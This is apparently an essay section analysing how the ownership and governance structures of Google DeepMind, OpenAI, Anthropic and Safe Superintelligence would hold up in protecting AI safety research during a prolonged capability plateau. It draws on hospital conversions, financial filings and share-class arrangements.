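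Loan size is a rough measure of whether a lender has kept to its purpose, because successful borrowers may come back for larger loans. Still, the result suggests that a lender can protect its mission by making it cheaper to carry out. An AI company could similarly use a plateau to make its safety tests cheaper, so that it can more easily keep running them when money is short.

Hospitals that convert from non-profit to for-profit ownership are a better test of whether ownership protects a founding purpose. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha (2014) compared 237 American hospitals that converted with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The converted hospitals' finances improved more, and their death rates and other measures of quality did not get worse relative to the other hospitals. They also did not treat a smaller share of poor or minority patients.

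An earlier study by Gabriel Picone, Shin-Yi Chou and Frank Sloan (2002) was less reassuring. In the first year or two after conversion, mortality rose while profits increased and staffing fell, though most of the decline in quality then went away. The two studies cover different decades, and hospitals or their regulators may have learned to manage conversions better. Hospitals also have doctors with professional duties of their own and government insurers that collect data on every patient. AI companies have nothing comparable, so the 2014 result is less reassuring for them than for hospitals.

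### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind's founders tried to protect its founding purpose after selling the company to Google in 2014. Google agreed to create an ethics board but never made its members public. For years afterwards, the founders sought a separate legal structure like those of non-profit groups, arguing that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind had told its staff so in the spring of that year.

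DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. Its smaller safeguards were fragile too. An outside panel reviewed DeepMind's health work, which used patient records from British hospitals, but the panel closed after Google moved that work into its own health division.

Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. Google's chief executive can replace the head of the combined unit, set its budget and rewrite its safety framework. He answers to Alphabet's board, which answers to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. Nobody else can block a decision. DeepMind's attempt at independence never got past negotiation because its owner refused.

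### OpenAI's non-profit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no shareholders. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a company that could take investment. The non-profit's board controlled the company, whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the non-profit.

The cap on investors' returns was meant to stop a few of them from owning most of the gains if AI transformed the economy. It would have had no effect in a plateau, because investors who might lose their money are not worried about a limit of 100 times their investment. Control of the board was supposed to protect the founding purpose where the cap did not.

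The board used that control on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also held shares they were about to sell at a price valuing OpenAI at $86 billion.

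The directors had acted within their legal powers, but they could not keep the company running without its staff and its supplier of computers. The dispute was also about whether the directors could trust Altman, and they cited no specific safety decision as their reason for removing him. The episode is therefore strong evidence about who holds power in a crisis, but weaker evidence about how a dispute over safety would go.

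OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and dropped the profit cap. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them.

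The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions for allowing the change. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's safety committee can require precautions and halt a release, making it the closest equivalent at an AI company to the Navy's separate authority over submarines. Delaware's attorney general must also receive advance notice of significant governance changes, and, as in the Hershey case, someone outside the organisation has standing to object.

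The main weakness is that the two boards overlap. At the time of the restructuring, every foundation director except the head of the safety committee also sat on the company's board. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to find a second foundation director who did not. People who have just approved a budget on the company's board are unlikely to overrule it on the foundation's. The foundation also holds most of its wealth in OpenAI shares.

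### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026, is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This status makes it harder for investors to sue directors who put safety ahead of profit, but it does less to make directors do so. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake sue to enforce the balance between profit and public benefit, which excludes the people whom an AI system might harm.

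Anthropic relies more on how it divides up the votes.

| Class of share | Held by | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which fills three of seven board seats | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Fills the other four board seats | No |
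| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly suppliers and partners, including Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |

Investors therefore can't vote out the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that issuing more Class A shares doesn't dilute the founders' majority either. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported beforehand that the extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

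The trust is supposed to protect the company's mission from everyone, including the founders. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust has five seats, one of which was empty when the company went public. Trustees choose one another by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. The four in office at the time were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

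Trustees choose directors and give advice. They have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they would influence a safety budget only through the directors they had chosen. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes a limit on their control of one of the four seats. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without cause, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to an employee vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder of Anthropic, sits on that committee.

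Without the special seat, three of the seven directors would be the trust's own. The founders and employees together can therefore deny the trust a reliable majority. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting them overrule the trust outright. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, which fits this reading.

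It is harder to say who can change the trust's rules. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) found no such provision in the charter in force before the listing and assumed it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Less than a month before the shares began trading, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

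The trust has barely used its majority. It gained the right to elect four directors in February 2026 and appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April. Another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. The trust's appointees therefore outnumbered the other directors for a few weeks at most. After that the board was split three to three, and under the charter examined, the chief executive broke ties. Nobody outside the company knows of a dispute in which this mattered. But the trust left a decisive seat empty for five months while the company prepared to go public, so it is not guarding its majority closely.

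The founders' power will also end eventually. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of them can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. Their power lapses altogether once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If founders left at the 11% yearly rate that SignalFire's figures imply for Anthropic's early recruits, the chance of such a lapse would be about 14% within five years and 62% within ten. The real chance is probably lower, since all seven have stayed for more than five years.

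Public shareholders would then elect three directors, and the trust would still elect four. The board would split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so that a new majority of shareholders couldn't replace everyone at once. This part of the design comes closest to planning for institutional constancy. It depends on trustees who by then would have been choosing their own successors for years.

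### Where Anthropic's money comes from

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale of shares alongside it. The private buyers included Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, all of which also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their shares carry no votes, but suppliers also have contracts. Zinner explains that these contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. He adds that having such rights doesn't prove that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

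Some of that financing is least reliable when Anthropic would need it most. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic would presumably miss in a slump. Broadcom's notes would help Anthropic pay for the chips it rents, but the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at the start of a five-year plateau, it would owe about $65 billion by the end.

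In *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) found $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in the company's October filing. Zinner puts all of the company's commitments at roughly $900 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. The Danish foundations that kept their companies for generations avoided obligations this large relative to their income.

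### Safe Superintelligence's plan to sell nothing

Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. The company said its only product would be a safe superintelligence, and this would shield its work from short-term commercial pressure. It has no customers to please or product launches to prepare for.

Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion from investors in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025, when they valued it at $32 billion. The company has not published rules on who elects its board or who can change its purpose, so protection of that purpose appears to depend mainly on the founders. In 2025, Meta tried to buy the company, but co-founder Ilya Sutskever refused to sell. Co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever became chief executive. The company's purpose survived, but the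 episode tested Sutskever's resolve more than any charter.

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said the company might release products before reaching its goal, because superintelligence might take a long time and because people would benefit from seeing powerful AI in use. By his account, then, a capability plateau might lead the company to start selling products.

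Releasing in stages could be a justified revision. The company might learn more about safety that way than from years of private research, and Sutskever gave the reason in advance. But it would also bring customers, and with them the pressures the company was founded to avoid. Cycorp went through the same change when contracts replaced its patient sponsors. It kept its goal but spent much of its time working on other people's databases.

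### Does profit work for safety or against it?

Some people think legal structures matter less than making safety profitable. Companies often act after a lawsuit or an investigation. Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, announced new protections after parents sued over a child's suicide, and xAI limited its image generator after California began investigating sexualised pictures. Cybersecurity became a large industry once break-ins became expensive. On this view, fines and demanding customers would do more for alignment than goodwill.

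Non-profit funding is also precarious. The FTX Future Fund granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in the months before its parent, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in 2022. A profitable company can pay for safety research without seeking outside funding, and its researchers can study the most capable models because it built them. Founder control doesn't necessarily deter investors either. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that since 1980, newly listed technology companies with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years. But successful founders can more easily demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the higher returns.

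The opposing argument is that staying at the frontier costs so much that only large technology companies and investors can pay for the computers, and they will fund only a developer that looks likely to earn the money back. A developer that put safety first at serious cost would lose its funding to a rival. On this view, special boards and trusts last because they haven't yet got in the way of profit. If they did, they would fail as OpenAI's board did in 2023, when it fired Sam Altman but he returned as chief executive within days and most of the directors who had removed him left.

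A plateau would strengthen part of each argument. If every company's models were about equally capable, banks and hospitals would choose between them on price and reliability, and a good safety record could win contracts. But customers would mostly reward fixes for the failures they notice, so the profit motive would give companies a reason to monitor and test current products, but little reason to fund research whose results nobody will buy for ten years.

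### Five flat years under each design

Suppose the best AI systems improve little between 2027 and 2032. Each company's AI revenue falls by half, and its investors ask it to lay off two thirds of its alignment researchers and rent out the computers those researchers use.

| Company | Who would decide | Who could overrule them | Strongest pressure on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's chief executive | Alphabet's board, and behind it Page and Brin | Better uses for the money elsewhere in Google |
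| OpenAI | Altman and the company's board | The OpenAI Foundation, which has mostly the same directors | New investors, without whom it can't pay its bills |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei and the board | The trust, within limits that founders and employees help to set | Computing contracts signed before the plateau |
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever and his board | Unknown | The next round of funding |

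Google would face the least financial pressure. Alphabet earned $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, so it could keep DeepMind's alignment researchers indefinitely if its leaders wanted to. Page and Brin have enough votes to stop outside shareholders from forcing cuts. But Google also has the weakest formal protection for safety, and DeepMind's staff couldn't refuse if Google's chief executive decided to move the money to search.

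If OpenAI's board treated the dismissal of 40 researchers as a safety question, the directors would have to ignore investors' returns, but they could weigh those returns if they treated it as an ordinary saving. The foundation's safety committee could still block an unsafe release, but that power would not cover the dismissals. The damage might show up only when the committee asked for evidence and nobody had time to produce it.

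The finances would leave the directors little room. OpenAI's revenue and adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 imply costs of about $21 billion. If revenue halved and costs stayed the same, it would lose about $16 billion a quarter, or $64 billion a year. Even without any votes, new investors could refuse to cover these losses until the company made cuts. The foundation would be defending the alignment team while the value of its own shares collapsed.

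Anthropic's public shareholders would lose any vote on the matter as long as most of the founders voted together. The request would go to Dario Amodei and the board. If he turned it down, the researchers would probably stay for the first few years, because the company has a lot of cash. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the listing, which comes to nearly $250 billion with the money from the listing.

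The contracts could change that. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so half that pace would be about $34 billion a year. If, for illustration, its $900 billion of commitments were spread evenly over ten years, it would owe $90 billion a year. The $56 billion annual gap would use up the cash in about four and a half years, even before staff were paid. Anthropic might renegotiate or rent its spare computers to others, although in a plateau many companies would be trying to do the same. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals unless AI can improve itself, so a long plateau would mean that its central plan had failed.

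Suppose that in the fifth year Amodei himself proposes the dismissals. The trust could try to appoint directors who would reject them. But the founders' allies on the nominating committee could send the choice for the special seat to the employees, whose jobs and shares would depend on keeping the company solvent. If the most committed staff had already left, the remaining voters would be the people who cared least about the dismissals, and the departures would have weakened the trust as well as the safety team.

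During a long plateau, Safe Superintelligence would have no revenue to lose, and most of its staff would presumably be working on safety in some form, but its investors would ask for a product. Three billion dollars could last a small research group several years, depending on how much computing it bought. After that, Sutskever would have to find investors willing to wait longer, shrink the company or sell something. No trust, foundation or attorney general is known to have a say in that choice.
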